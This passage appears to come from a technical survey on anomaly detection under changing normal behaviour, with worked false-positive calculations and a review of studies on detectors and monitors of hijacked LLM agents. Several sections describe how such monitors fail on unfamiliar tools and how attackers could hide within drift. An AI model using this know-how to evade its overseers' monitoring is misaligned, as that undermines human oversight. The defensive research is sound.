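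If the measurements differ slightly between the two cases, the two probabilities can add up to at most 1 + TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the measurements in each case. Tavakkoli and colleagues use this limit for single attacks, and here it is applied to a whole change in activity.

Because a detector cannot tell normal drift from a real anomaly, Han and colleagues have people label some of the recent observations before the model learns from them. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) describes the same difficulty for a model that predicts which customers will leave a business. Someone monitoring the customers' ages and page visits cannot tell a harmless change from a harmful one without data on who actually left.

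Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, demonstrated this on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. He changed the loans' recorded outcomes but not the applicants' data, which altered the relation between the two that a credit model is supposed to learn. Four monitors tracked the applicants' data and the model's scores, uncertainty and confidence. Changing the outcomes had no effect on their readings in any period. This was certain in advance because none of the monitors used the outcomes, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the logic. The monitors did respond when he changed the applicants' data.

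Monitors of this kind can also react to changes that do not matter. Solozobov cites Eck and colleagues' study of supply-chain models, in which every test for drift was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. Large samples make this likely. If the office-assistant company compares 100,000 scores from one day with 100,000 from another, the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, at the 5% level, detects a difference when the share of sessions below some score differs between the days by about 0.6 percentage points. Two ordinary working days could easily differ by that much.

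Whether a change matters also depends on the detector. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) illustrates how the same shift in data can harm one model but not another. For instance, longer sessions may cause false alarms in a detector that counts tool calls but not in one that checks only recipients.

The argument is valid, but it applies only where the measurements are the same or nearly the same. A defender can try to avoid that situation or use knowledge from other sources.

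### Richer measurements

The detector could probably distinguish the backup tool from the newsletter if it also recorded what users asked for, because only the backup tool's users asked for a backup.

Maggi and colleagues tested this idea on websites. They extended a detector that monitored visitors' requests so that it also read the pages the site sent back, because a page's links and forms show which requests are likely to come next. If a page contains a new form with a field for the time zone, the detector can treat a request that fills in that field as normal.

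They then introduced artificial changes into recorded traffic from 823 web applications. The extension prevented false alarms for all 13,499 new page sequences and new fields, each of which caused one without it. Changed values in existing fields were much harder to handle, since a page seldom lists every value a visitor may type. Of 5,785 such changes, 4,821 still caused false alarms.

The results were perfect partly because the researchers also edited the recorded pages to match each new sequence and field. Zanetti later tested the method in simulated and real settings in *Concept-drift in web-based IDS* and found that it meaningfully reduced only one type of alarm.

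The method also assumes that no attacker controls the website. An attacker who did could add a malicious link to a page, and the detector would then treat requests that use it as normal. Maggi and colleagues reply that the attacker's requests would raise alarms during the break-in, but this assumes that the detector can recognise the break-in.

An agent's gateway could use a similar method by reading the list of tools the company offers its agents. User requests would be more informative, but confidentiality rules often make them unavailable, which is partly why Liu and colleagues designed their detector to work without prompts. Even with richer measurements, the argument still applies to any harmless change and attack that produce the same values for all of them. But an attacker has to imitate more, which is difficult if some of the measurements come from a source he cannot alter.

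### Expected size and speed

One might instead judge a change by its size and speed. Maggi and colleagues suggest that if all of a site's visitors change their behaviour in the same way, the site itself has probably changed. An update easily causes such a change, which most attackers would struggle to produce.

This is reasonable, and Bayes' rule shows what it achieves. When two explanations predict the same measurements equally well, the measurements leave their relative odds unchanged:

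P(tool | x) / P(attack | x) = P(tool) / P(attack)

Suppose new tools cause a change of this kind 12 times a year and attacks cause one every five years. The odds are 60 to 1 in favour of a tool. A company that always attributes the change to a new tool will be right about 98% of the time, but it will miss all of these attacks. Expecting a tool makes the company right more often on average but doesn't help it distinguish a tool from an attack. That expectation comes from experience of earlier changes rather than from the new measurements.

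Attackers can also exploit these expectations. If the company accepts slow changes as harmless, an attacker can hijack a few more sessions each week. If it accepts changes that affect everyone at once, an attacker's instruction in a widely read newsletter may be mistaken for an update.

Some methods presented as able to recognise harmful change without labels depend on this kind of knowledge. Solozobov describes one by Amoukou and colleagues in which a second model is trained to estimate the first one's errors. This can work as long as errors keep occurring in familiar circumstances, but the second model can also go out of date.

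### Deployment logs and other outside records

A company can use its deployment log, the record of when it changes its software, to tell the two cases apart even when their measurements are identical. Suppose the log shows that six customers received the backup tool at nine o'clock on Tuesday. If the uploads began a few minutes later, and only at those six customers, the tool is by far the better explanation. If the log has no entry, or the uploads began on Monday, the company should investigate.

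A deployment log can explain an overall change in behaviour, but not whether a particular session is legitimate. Once a backup tool is in use, a hijacked agent can upload files with it, and that session will look like thousands of harmless ones. Many changes, such as those caused by tax season or a new supplier, begin with users and never appear in the log. Attackers who can write to the log can also add false entries to explain the changes they cause.

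For those changes, the company can ask people about a sample of sessions. If half of the 5,000 uploads were malicious, a random sample of 20 would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being entirely harmless. If 1% were malicious, the chance would be 82%. A small sample can therefore rule out an attack as the main cause of the change, but it could easily miss 50 thefts among 4,950 backups.

### Whether AI agents have a stable normal

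AI agents may not have a settled pattern of benign activity, because what they do depends on the task. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* that an agent may choose steps nobody specified and open systems that the person who assigned the task never uses. To judge such a step, a security team may need to know what the agent was asked to do and whose permissions it used. Some agents also exist too briefly to have a history. One security chief gave the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, where a team might see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it.

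In a 2026 survey by the security company Abnormal AI, 46% of security professionals called their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines of normal agent behaviour (Geller, 2026, *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*). About two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective.

Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in the problem. It added a product called AI Agent Security a month before the survey came out (Lagonsin, 2026, *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products*). The answers are also self-assessments, not measurements of how agents behave. Only about half of the respondents' organisations kept baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins, so some who answered "not at all effective" may not have tried baselining agents.

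Behaviour can be varied without changing over time. Suppose that 3% of the office assistant's sessions every week involve a task that no user has requested before. Nobody can predict the tasks, but the share of unfamiliar sessions is steady, and the distribution of anomaly scores may be steady too. This variety makes attacks harder to notice, which is a problem for premise 2. Premise 4 fails only when the overall pattern changes, for example when the share of unfamiliar sessions rises to 10%.

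A narrower definition of normal can reduce the variety a detector has to learn. The hospital agent has one job, and its detector learns which steps belong to that job. Zavrak notes that this approach needs labelled templates for each scenario, which is manageable for a hospital's referrals but much harder for general office work. If the company divided its 100,000 daily sessions evenly among 5,000 kinds of task, the profile for each kind would have only 20 new sessions a day to learn from, and a new kind of task would start with none.

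Agents may behave even more regularly than people while their software stays the same, since thousands of them can share one language model. But when the company replaces that model, all of them can change their behaviour on the same night, which office workers seldom do.

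## Why a fixed threshold raises more false positives as normal changes

Suppose the company replaces its agents' language model overnight. The detector keeps its old normal profile and threshold, and the next morning it scores thousands of sessions that differ slightly from those in the profile. This could cause ten extra false positives or ten thousand, depending on how the change affects the scores of benign sessions.

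To work through some examples, let the benign scores follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 2.326, because 1% of such a distribution lies above that value. The company therefore starts with about 1,000 false positives a day. If the benign scores later have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, the FPR becomes:

FPR = 1 − Φ((2.326 − m) / s)

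Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

### How benign scores cross the threshold

In the simplest case, every score rises by the same amount. For example, the new language model might check the calendar before it drafts any reply, which would make each session look slightly less normal. If scores rise by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.326 standard deviations above the new mean, and 9.2% of benign sessions exceed it. The company then gets about 9,240 false positives a day.

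Scores can also become more varied while their average stays the same, so tracking only the average would miss the change. This could happen if users gave their agents both more routine errands and more ambitious projects. If the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.5, the threshold is 2.326/1.5 = 1.551 standard deviations above the mean. The FPR is then 6.0%, or about 6,050 false positives a day.

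Finally, most sessions may stay the same while a new kind of benign session appears. Suppose 5% of sessions use a new backup tool and half of those score above the threshold:

FPR = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%

That is about 3,450 false positives a day, roughly 2,500 of them from the backup tool. Behaviour that is familiar to the company can still be new to the detector. Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Normality Shifts* that limited training data often cover only part of normal behaviour. A detector can therefore receive valid but unfamiliar sessions on its first day.

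A company that is rarely attacked needs an FPR much lower than 1%, but the stricter threshold this requires is more sensitive to change. A threshold of 3.719 gives an FPR of 0.01%, or ten false positives a day. The table applies the same three changes at both thresholds. It assumes the new group's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.326 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Change in benign scores | False positives a day, threshold 2.326 | False positives a day, threshold 3.719 |
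|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 |
| Mean rises by 1 | 9,240 | 330 |
| Standard deviation grows to 1.5 | 6,050 | 660 |
| New group makes up 5% of sessions | 3,450 | 420 |

The rise in the mean multiplies false positives by 9 at the lower threshold and by 33 at the higher one, because a bell curve thins out faster further into its tail. The higher threshold still gives the company far fewer false positives in every row. However, three reviewers who can check 96 alarms a day would go from having plenty of time to receiving three to seven times as many alarms as they can check.

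Anomaly scores rise more the further normal behaviour moves from the training data. *COMET* (2026) describes a detector for time series that compares short stretches of data with typical patterns learned in training. These patterns fit most test data that are close to the training data, but after a larger shift they match normal stretches poorly, so the scores of those stretches rise and cause false alarms.

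### Changes that hide attacks

Some changes lower the benign scores instead. Suppose the detector gives higher scores to sessions with more tool calls, and the new language model finishes every task in fewer calls. If benign scores fall by one standard deviation, the FPR drops from 1% to 0.04%, or 44 false positives a day, which the company might mistake for an improvement.

Hijacked sessions may also need fewer calls. Suppose the attack scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.168 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a recall of 80% at the original threshold. If these scores also fall by one, their mean is 2.168 and recall drops to 44%. The company then misses between five and six of its ten daily hijackings instead of two, while its reviewers receive fewer alarms. A fall in the number of alarms is therefore not evidence that the profile still describes benign activity.

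### Inputs the model never met in training

A fourth mechanism differs from the examples so far, which assume that scores still measure roughly what they did before. A model may receive a kind of input that was absent from its training data, such as the name of a tool that did not exist when the model was trained. The model never learned how to treat that input, so its score is close to arbitrary and can be far too high or far too low.

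An autoencoder can give an unusual session too low an anomaly score. Suppose that in past sessions, agents sent one message for every contact they looked up, and never more than 20 in a session. A linear autoencoder can compress the two counts into one number and restore both from it, because they always lie on a straight line. A session with 1,000 lookups and 1,000 messages lies on the same line, so the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly and gives it an anomaly score of zero, even though it is at least 50 times as large as any session in the training data.

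*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) finds that more complicated autoencoders can also reconstruct inputs outside the range of their training data, both in theory and with real data. It recommends that users at least check their own model for this problem.

### Hijacked agents with unfamiliar tools

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how unfamiliar tools affect detectors for AI agents. They used two collections of traces. In the first, AgentDrift, each of the 103 tools belongs to only one of five areas of work, and some harmless sessions, called "hard negatives", resemble attacks. The second, AgentDojo, provided 2,294 hijacked and 392 benign traces recorded from five language models.

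Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors and also tested a monitor that needed no training on either collection:

- A behavioural classifier used ten features, such as the length of the session and the average length of tool results.
- A tool-count classifier used the same ten features and the number of calls to each known tool.
- A sequence network read the names of the tools in order, along with the ten features.
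- A step-embedding network converted the full text of each step into numbers, following the published design of DriftNet.
- A text classifier used the frequencies of words in the session.
- The monitor, AlignmentCheck, is a prompt released by Meta that asks a language model to judge the agent's actions.

The five trained detectors are classifiers, but they are relevant to premise 4 because each applies a threshold set on past data to sessions that differ from those data. For the main tests, Abbasi and colleagues set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data and then left it fixed.

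Some of these detectors would overwhelm reviewers even if normal behaviour didn't change. With familiar tools, the tool-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. At the office-assistant company, where attacks are 200 times rarer, its precision would be about 0.04%.

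The FPR also depended on the kind of harmless session. The tool-count classifier flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. The 7.6% precision comes from a mixture with 27% hard negatives. So an FPR measured in one month may not hold in the next, even if no new kinds of session appear. If users begin to send more files to outside firms, for example, the mixture changes and so does the FPR.

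Abbasi and colleagues tested the detector on unfamiliar tools by hiding the names of more and more tools in the same test sessions. This reduced coverage, the share of tool calls that used tools from the detector's training data, from 100% to zero.

| Detector | FPR, all tools known | FPR, no tools known | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural classifier | 28.4% | 28.4% | 0.830 | 0.830 |
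| Tool-count classifier | 19.2% | 65.7% | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Sequence network | 4.5% | 73.7% | 0.936 | 0.674 |

At the office-assistant company, the sequence network's false positives would rise from about 4,500 a day to 73,700. The agents in the test behaved the same before and after, so the whole increase came from how the detectors handled unfamiliar names. The order of the three detectors also reversed when roughly half of the tool calls were unfamiliar. The sequence network ranked sessions best when every tool was familiar and worst when none was. A company that chose among the three by testing them on familiar tools would therefore have chosen the one that later did worst.

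### Why unfamiliar tools raised the scores

To trace the errors, Abbasi and colleagues removed one area of work and all its tools from training, then tested on that area. The tool-count classifier adds up weighted features to get a logit, the logarithm of the estimated odds of an attack. In sessions from the missing area, every tool count was zero, which never happened in training. The classifier added 1.65 to 1.90 to the logit of every such session, multiplying the odds by about five to seven. Only 11% to 15% of training sessions received as large an addition from their tools.

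The sequence network represents all unknown tools with a single list of numbers. No training session contained an unknown tool, so training never gave those numbers a useful meaning. Thresholds failed in the missing areas for every copy of the network, each started from different random values, but the direction of the failure varied between copies. This is good evidence that the scores were arbitrary rather than reasonable responses to strange sessions.

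Abbasi and colleagues fixed this with a form of dropout. During training, they replaced each tool name with the "unknown" marker with a probability of 20%, so the network had to learn to work without it. The FPR then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names they hid. The AUROC with familiar tools was 0.943, slightly better than without dropout. It still fell to 0.794 when no tools were known, because the network still lacked the information that the names provide.

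Thresholds also failed in the step-embedding network, which has no untrained inputs because it treats a new tool's name as ordinary text. Its AUROC stayed above 0.9 in every missing area, so it still ranked attacks above most harmless sessions. Yet its FPR rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in the medical, coding and web areas, and its recall fell from 79.6% in the test with familiar areas to 34.5% in banking and 62.0% in email. Abbasi and colleagues retrained the network and reset its threshold by the same method for each missing area, but this method led to too many false alarms in some areas and missed attacks in others.

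Abbasi and colleagues also tried recalibrating without labels. They took 200 sessions from the missing area and moved the threshold until the detector flagged the same share of sessions as it had in familiar areas. This reduced the tool-count classifier's average FPR to between 22% and 31%. But when they assumed a 2% attack rate, the sequence network caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. Moving the threshold can restore the old number of alarms, but it doesn't improve how well the detector ranks attacks above normal sessions.

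The results from missing areas are more extreme than most companies should expect, because every tool in a missing area was unfamiliar, while adding a calendar tool leaves an agent's other tools in place. When Abbasi and colleagues left out groups of AgentDojo tasks instead, the tool-count classifier did not consistently perform worse than the behavioural one. They also planned many of the analyses after seeing related results. The effect of hiding names is more convincing than the exact percentages, because the cause is visible in the models and training on the missing input largely removed the rise in false positives.

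### From one benchmark to another

Moving a detector to another company's agents would change the tools, the tasks and the style of the traces at once. To approximate this, Abbasi and colleagues took the detectors trained on *AgentDrift* and tested them on AgentDojo. Every trained detector had an AUROC between 0.473 and 0.520, about the same as chance. The tool-count classifier flagged 22.4% of benign sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The text classifier flagged nothing, so its false-positive rate was zero but it missed every attack.

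The difficulty of AgentDojo does not explain this result, because the same kinds of detector reached AUROCs of 0.741 to 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on AgentDojo itself. One reason is that each collection contained clues that had little to do with hijacking. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of benign training sessions but fewer than 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked traces and no benign ones.

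The monitor did transfer, reaching an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It prompts a language model with the user's request and the agent's actions to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It has no learned profile of local activity that could become outdated, but it needs the user's request, which a company may have to keep confidential. Abbasi and colleagues do not claim that the monitor worked because it judged actions against requests. They also note that Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have made the result too favourable.

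Good ranking did not lead to reliable alarms here either. With its own alarm rule, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of benign AgentDojo traces. The Claude version flagged only 3.8% of them, but 31.3% of harmless AgentDrift sessions. Even a 3.8% rate would give the office-assistant company about 3,800 false positives a day.

The experiment covered only one pair of collections, in one direction. The second collection had few benign traces, and the experiment included no attackers who adapted to the detectors. The two collections also differ in so many ways that the experiment cannot show which difference made the trained detectors fail.

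### Years of network traffic

Artificial changes can be more abrupt than real ones, so records of real activity over several years are a useful comparison. Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022), in *AnoShift*, used traffic that Kyoto University recorded from 2006 to 2015 with 348 honeypots, machines that imitate ordinary computers to attract attackers. They trained eleven detectors on data from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on separate data from the same years and on later data. These are the AUROCs for four of the detectors:

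| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.350 |
| Autoencoder | 0.810 | 0.441 | 0.200 |
| Deep SVDD (distance from a learned centre) | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
| BERT (prediction of hidden features) | 0.845 | 0.861 | 0.282 |

An AUROC of 0.2 means that a benign observation scored higher than an attack in four out of five random pairs. None of the eleven detectors had an AUROC above 0.504 on the last two years. Dragoi and colleagues found that benign traffic from those years was far from the benign training data, while the attacks had come to resemble that training data. Part of the change came from DNS traffic, which looks up internet addresses and rose from 4% of traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

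*AnoShift* is strong evidence that a profile can become worse than useless over several years. It does not measure how fast false positives accumulate, because AUROC is not calculated at a fixed threshold. Honeypots are also unusual places to study normal behaviour. Attacks made up 89.5% of the data, whereas a company's computers receive far more legitimate traffic.

Koumar, Hynek and colleagues (2026), in *CESNET-TimeSeries26*, provide newer data from a more ordinary setting, a network that connects Czech universities and research institutions and serves about half a million people a day. The main record covers 995 days up to June 2026. They compared the first year with the second for 3,541 addresses, institutions and parts of institutions, and the distribution of the number of connections differed significantly in 82.6% of cases. The change was also substantial. In the median case, the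 widest gap between the two years' cumulative distributions was 25 percentage points. On average, connections fell by about a quarter, so a detector that flags heavy traffic could have become less sensitive with its threshold unchanged.

Koumar and colleagues also trained a forecasting model on one year of traffic and left it unchanged for the next 20 months. Its median error rose from 25.5% to 123.9%, on a scale that runs to 200%. When the same kind of model was retrained every 30 days, its error stayed near 29.5%, so the later traffic was not much harder to predict. The study measured forecast errors rather than alarms, but many detectors raise an alarm when traffic differs from a forecast by more than a fixed amount. For those detectors, larger errors on ordinary traffic would mean more false positives.

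Some of the largest changes happen every year. Traffic drops sharply at Christmas, and a detector trained on less than a year of data will flag the drop unless it is configured to ignore it. Koumar and colleagues used the other years in the record to calculate a normal baseline for each season. Against that baseline, Christmas and summer deviated by only 0.5 to 1.2 standardised units, while a partial failure of the monitoring equipment still reached 3.0.

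Summer also affects institutions differently. About a third of them have less than half their usual traffic, and another third have at least as much as during term. At a company with many kinds of customer, a season could similarly widen the spread of scores rather than move them all together.

A threshold's actual false-positive rate (FPR) stays much closer to its target when the threshold is set on data from the same period as the test data. Ahmed randomly divided benign records from each of three system logs into reference, calibration and test sets. With thresholds set for a 5% FPR, the actual rates were between 3.8% and 4.6%. Random division spreads any change over time evenly across the sets, so this result supports the calibration method but is not evidence about how a threshold performs when it stays in place for years.

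### A mild change in photographs

In one experiment, a fixed threshold still worked fairly well after a real change in normal data. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for adversarial images one batch at a time. It compares 50 new images with 100 clean reference images and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The test uses the features that an image classifier computes just before it chooses a label.

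One of their two measurements, variance discrepancy, compares how spread out the features are:

V = 1 − average similarity between different images in a set

variance discrepancy = (V of the reference set − V of the new batch)²

The other measurement adds random noise to each image many times and records how the features vary. Adversarial images tend to lie close to the point where the classifier changes its answer, so their features should vary less steadily under noise. To set the threshold, Zhou and colleagues pool the two sets, shuffle the images between them many times, and choose a value that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed.

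For the harmless change, Zhou and colleagues replaced the usual test photographs with CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs of the same ten kinds of object. The noise measurement flagged 7.8% of the harmless batches and variance discrepancy flagged 9.8%, compared with the intended 5%. Both flagged every batch of adversarial images. They report these results for each measurement separately, not for the combined test that gives *USAD* its name.

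The harmless change raised the false-positive rate even in this favourable case, but the attacks produced much larger values. When Zhou and colleagues raised the thresholds until only 1% of the harmless new batches exceeded them, the two measurements still detected 99.6% and 99.9% of the attacked batches. Setting these thresholds required harmless images from the new collection, which a company might not have before the change.

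Every image in those attacked batches was adversarial. In another experiment, with a stronger version of the attack, only 1% of the images in each batch of 1,000 were adversarial, and the combined test flagged 6.7% of batches, not much more than the 5% it would flag by chance. This matters at the office-assistant company, where 100,000 sessions would form 2,000 batches of 50, and at most ten would contain a hijacking. If the company flagged 7.8% of its harmless batches, reviewers would receive about 155 batches a day, or some 7,700 sessions. Batches would work better for catching someone who copies a model, because all the queries from one account may belong to the attack.

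### Why the cases differ

The harmless changes in these experiments varied widely in size. One can compare them roughly by assuming that benign scores follow a bell curve and that only the mean moved, then calculating how far it must have risen to produce the observed change in FPR.

| Case | FPR before | FPR after | Implied rise, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise measurement, new photographs | 5% (intended) | 7.8% | 0.2 |
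| Variance discrepancy, new photographs | 5% (intended) | 9.8% | 0.3 |
| Tool-count classifier, all tool names hidden | 19.2% | 65.7% | 1.3 |
| Sequence network, all tool names hidden | 4.5% | 73.7% | 2.3 |

The new photographs still showed familiar objects, so the image classifier had learned how to process them, whereas the sequence network received a marker it had never seen in training. This difference probably explains much of the gap, especially since dropout almost eliminated the rise in the network's FPR. The lenient threshold in the image experiment also kept the relative increase in FPR smaller. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the change that doubled variance discrepancy's FPR from 5% would almost quadruple an FPR of 0.01%.

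Whether a fixed threshold can work also depends on where the attacks lie relative to the old normal data. The adversarial images lay much further from the reference images than the harmless new photographs did, so a threshold could separate them. In the Kyoto traffic, the attacks moved towards the old profile as benign traffic moved away from it, so no threshold on scores measured against that profile can work well.

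A detector can rank attacks below benign sessions even when its features still separate the two. Suppose a single feature is 0 in benign sessions and 3 in attacks, and the anomaly score is the distance from 0. If a software update lowers the feature by 4 in every session, benign sessions move to −4 and score 4, while attacks move to −1 and score 1. Every attack now ranks below every benign session. Measuring distance from −4 instead restores the original scores of 0 for benign sessions and 3 for attacks.

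Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Renormaly*. A reversible change that affects all observations in the same way destroys no information, and only the reference for normal needs to move. Information is lost when the change varies between observations along the direction that separates normal cases from anomalies. In the single-feature example above, this would happen if the update raised the feature by 3 in some sessions but not others, and nothing in the trace showed which. A value of 3 could then come from either a benign session or an attack.

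Cao and colleagues tested detectors that look for defects in photographs of manufactured products. When the lighting, background or viewpoint changed, the detectors' AUROC fell by an average of 20 to 45 percentage points, depending on the network that supplied the features. The researchers then added 16 photographs of normal products, taken under the new conditions, to the reference data without changing the networks. This recovered a median of at least 93% of the loss for each network, so the features could still distinguish most defects. Four photographs recovered much of the loss, provided someone had first checked that the products in them had no defects.

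## Moving the threshold as conditions change

When a detector's benign scores have shifted, the easiest repair is recalibration, which moves the threshold without changing the scoring model. In the bell-curve example, benign scores rose by one standard deviation and the FPR went from 1% to 9.2%. Raising the threshold by the same amount, from 2.326 to 3.326, brings the FPR back to 1%. The company doesn't know in advance how far scores will move, so it needs a rule for setting the threshold from recent scores.

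### A rolling quantile

The simplest rule keeps the last w scores and sets the threshold at the k-th highest of them, where α is the share of sessions that should raise an alarm:

k = α(w + 1)

With 999 scores and an α of 1%, the threshold is the tenth highest score. This is the conformal p-value rule with a calibration set that changes over time. *FIRCE* (2026), a framework for detecting network intrusions, keeps a buffer of recent traffic for this purpose.

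As with any conformal calibration set, a target false-positive rate of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 scores, which the office-assistant company collects in about two and a half hours. But with a window that short, the threshold is the highest score in the window, which varies a lot by chance. Even if normal behaviour stays the same, the threshold could produce anything from 0.3 to 37 false positives a day (a 95% range). A one-week window uses the 70th highest score and narrows the range to 8 to 12.

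However, long windows react slowly. Suppose α is 1%, the window covers a week, and benign scores rise overnight by one standard deviation. The FPR jumps to 9.2%. It is still 4.7% after one day and 1.9% after three and a half days, and it returns to 1% only when the last old scores leave the window. A one-day window recovers in a day, but it sets Monday morning's threshold from Sunday's sessions, which may differ from Monday's.

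Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, weight the past scores instead of simply keeping or dropping them. Their method learns weights between 0 and 1 that make recent p-values as evenly spread as possible, so past scores that resemble the present ones count for more. For any weights w₁, w₂ and so on chosen in advance, the false-positive rate satisfies:

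FPR ≤ α + (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …) / (1 + w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the sequence of scores and the same sequence with the new score and the i-th old score swapped. It is zero if the data are exchangeable. The bound is of little use when the target false-positive rate is very low. If the weighted average of the distances is 0.01 and the target is 0.01%, the bound guarantees only a rate of at most about 1%.

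Martinez Gil and colleagues tested the method on seven collections of time series, using the errors of a forecasting model, Chronos, as anomaly scores. The method's false-positive rate averaged 7.7%, compared with 11.1% for a conformal threshold calibrated once. They chose each threshold afterwards using the labels, so these are not the rates an operator would get by setting a 1% target. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.310 to 0.355, a modest gain given how widely results varied between collections.

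The F1 scores are much higher, at 0.912 and 0.863, but they are point-adjusted, so one alarm anywhere in an anomalous stretch counts as detecting the whole stretch. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites two studies showing that point adjustment inflates the scores of near-random detectors.

### Thresholds from extreme value theory

A rolling quantile cannot estimate how often scores will exceed the highest one in its window. Engineers faced the same problem after the North Sea flood of 1953, when the Netherlands needed dikes that could withstand waves higher than any on record. Extreme value theory makes such estimates possible by extrapolating from the highest recorded values, because the tails of most common distributions take one of a few shapes.

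Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, apply it to alarm thresholds. They pick a fairly high level t, such as the score that 98% of observations fall below, and look only at the excesses above it. For a high enough t, these approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X − t > x, given X > t) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how large the excesses are, and the shape ξ describes how slowly the tail thins out. If N of n scores exceed t, the chance that a score exceeds some higher threshold θ is about N/n times this expression with x = θ − t. Setting the product equal to the wanted probability q and solving for θ gives:

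θ = t + (σ/ξ) × [(qn/N)^(−ξ) − 1]

Suppose the company has 10,000 scores, of which 200 exceed t = 50, and the fit gives σ = 4 and ξ = 0.1. With q = 0.01%, qn/N is 0.005 and the threshold is 77.9. If ξ were 0.2, the threshold would be 87.7. An estimate of ξ from 200 excesses can easily be wrong by 0.1, so this method avoids the noise of relying on the single highest score but adds uncertainty about the shape of the tail. Unlike the conformal rule, this method has no exact guarantee for a finite sample.

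Siffer and colleagues' algorithm, SPOT, starts by fitting the tail to about 1,000 initial scores. If a new score is above θ, SPOT raises an alarm and leaves the score out of the fit. If the score is between t and θ, SPOT adds it to the excesses and fits the tail again. If the score is below t, SPOT only adds one to n.

A test of SPOT used recorded internet traffic containing attackers' scans, which send many packets that request new connections. The score was the share of such packets in each 50-millisecond window. With q set to 0.01% of windows, SPOT found 86% of the malicious flows and flagged fewer than 4% of the benign ones. These two percentages are hard to compare with q because each flagged window contained several flows, which all counted as flagged.

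SPOT assumes the distribution of scores stays the same. For changing data, Siffer and colleagues added a variant, DSPOT, that subtracts the average of the last d normal scores before fitting the tail. DSPOT follows a slow rise or fall, but assumes the deviations around the average keep the same distribution. In satellite measurements of a magnetic field, large upward peaks stopped about halfway through the record, but the upper threshold stayed high because DSPOT keeps every peak. Keeping only the latest peaks would fix this, but would require choosing another window length.

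Both versions also treat every score above the threshold as an anomaly and exclude it from later updates. If a new backup tool's sessions all score above θ, SPOT flags every one without adapting to them. A rolling quantile would instead adapt to all high scores, including those from any attacks. Which response is right can't be determined from the scores alone.

Later detectors still use SPOT, sometimes with manual corrections. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies the SPOT threshold by an extra factor, which brings back a setting that SPOT was meant to remove.

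### Feedback from each alarm

A third way is to adjust the threshold after every session, according to whether it raised an alarm:

θ(t + 1) = θ(t) + η × (alarm(t) − α)

Here alarm(t) is 1 if session t raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. The threshold rises by η(1 − α) after an alarm and falls by ηα after a session without one. With a target of 10% and a step size of 10, it rises by 9 or falls by 1:

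| Session | Threshold | Score | Alarm | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 48 | No | 59 |
| 2 | 59 | 63 | Yes | 68 |
| 3 | 68 | 55 | No | 67 |
| 4 | 67 | 70 | Yes | 76 |
| 5 | 76 | 61 | No | 75 |

Session 5 scored higher than session 1's threshold but raised no alarm, because two alarms had already pushed the threshold up.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced a version that adjusts the level of a rolling quantile instead of the threshold itself. In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) showed that this version is a special case of the rule above, which they call quantile tracking.

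To see why the alarm rate approaches α, add up the changes over T sessions. If A of them raised alarms, the total is:

θ(T + 1) − θ(1) = η × (A − αT)

Dividing by ηT gives the gap between the actual alarm rate and the target:

A/T − α = [θ(T + 1) − θ(1)] / (ηT)

Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 100. The threshold rises only after an alarm, and no session can trigger one once the threshold is above 100, so the threshold never exceeds 100 + η(1 − α). It falls only after a session without an alarm, and every session triggers one once the threshold is at or below 0, so it never drops below −ηα. The numerator is therefore at most 100 + η in size, and the gap shrinks towards zero as T grows.

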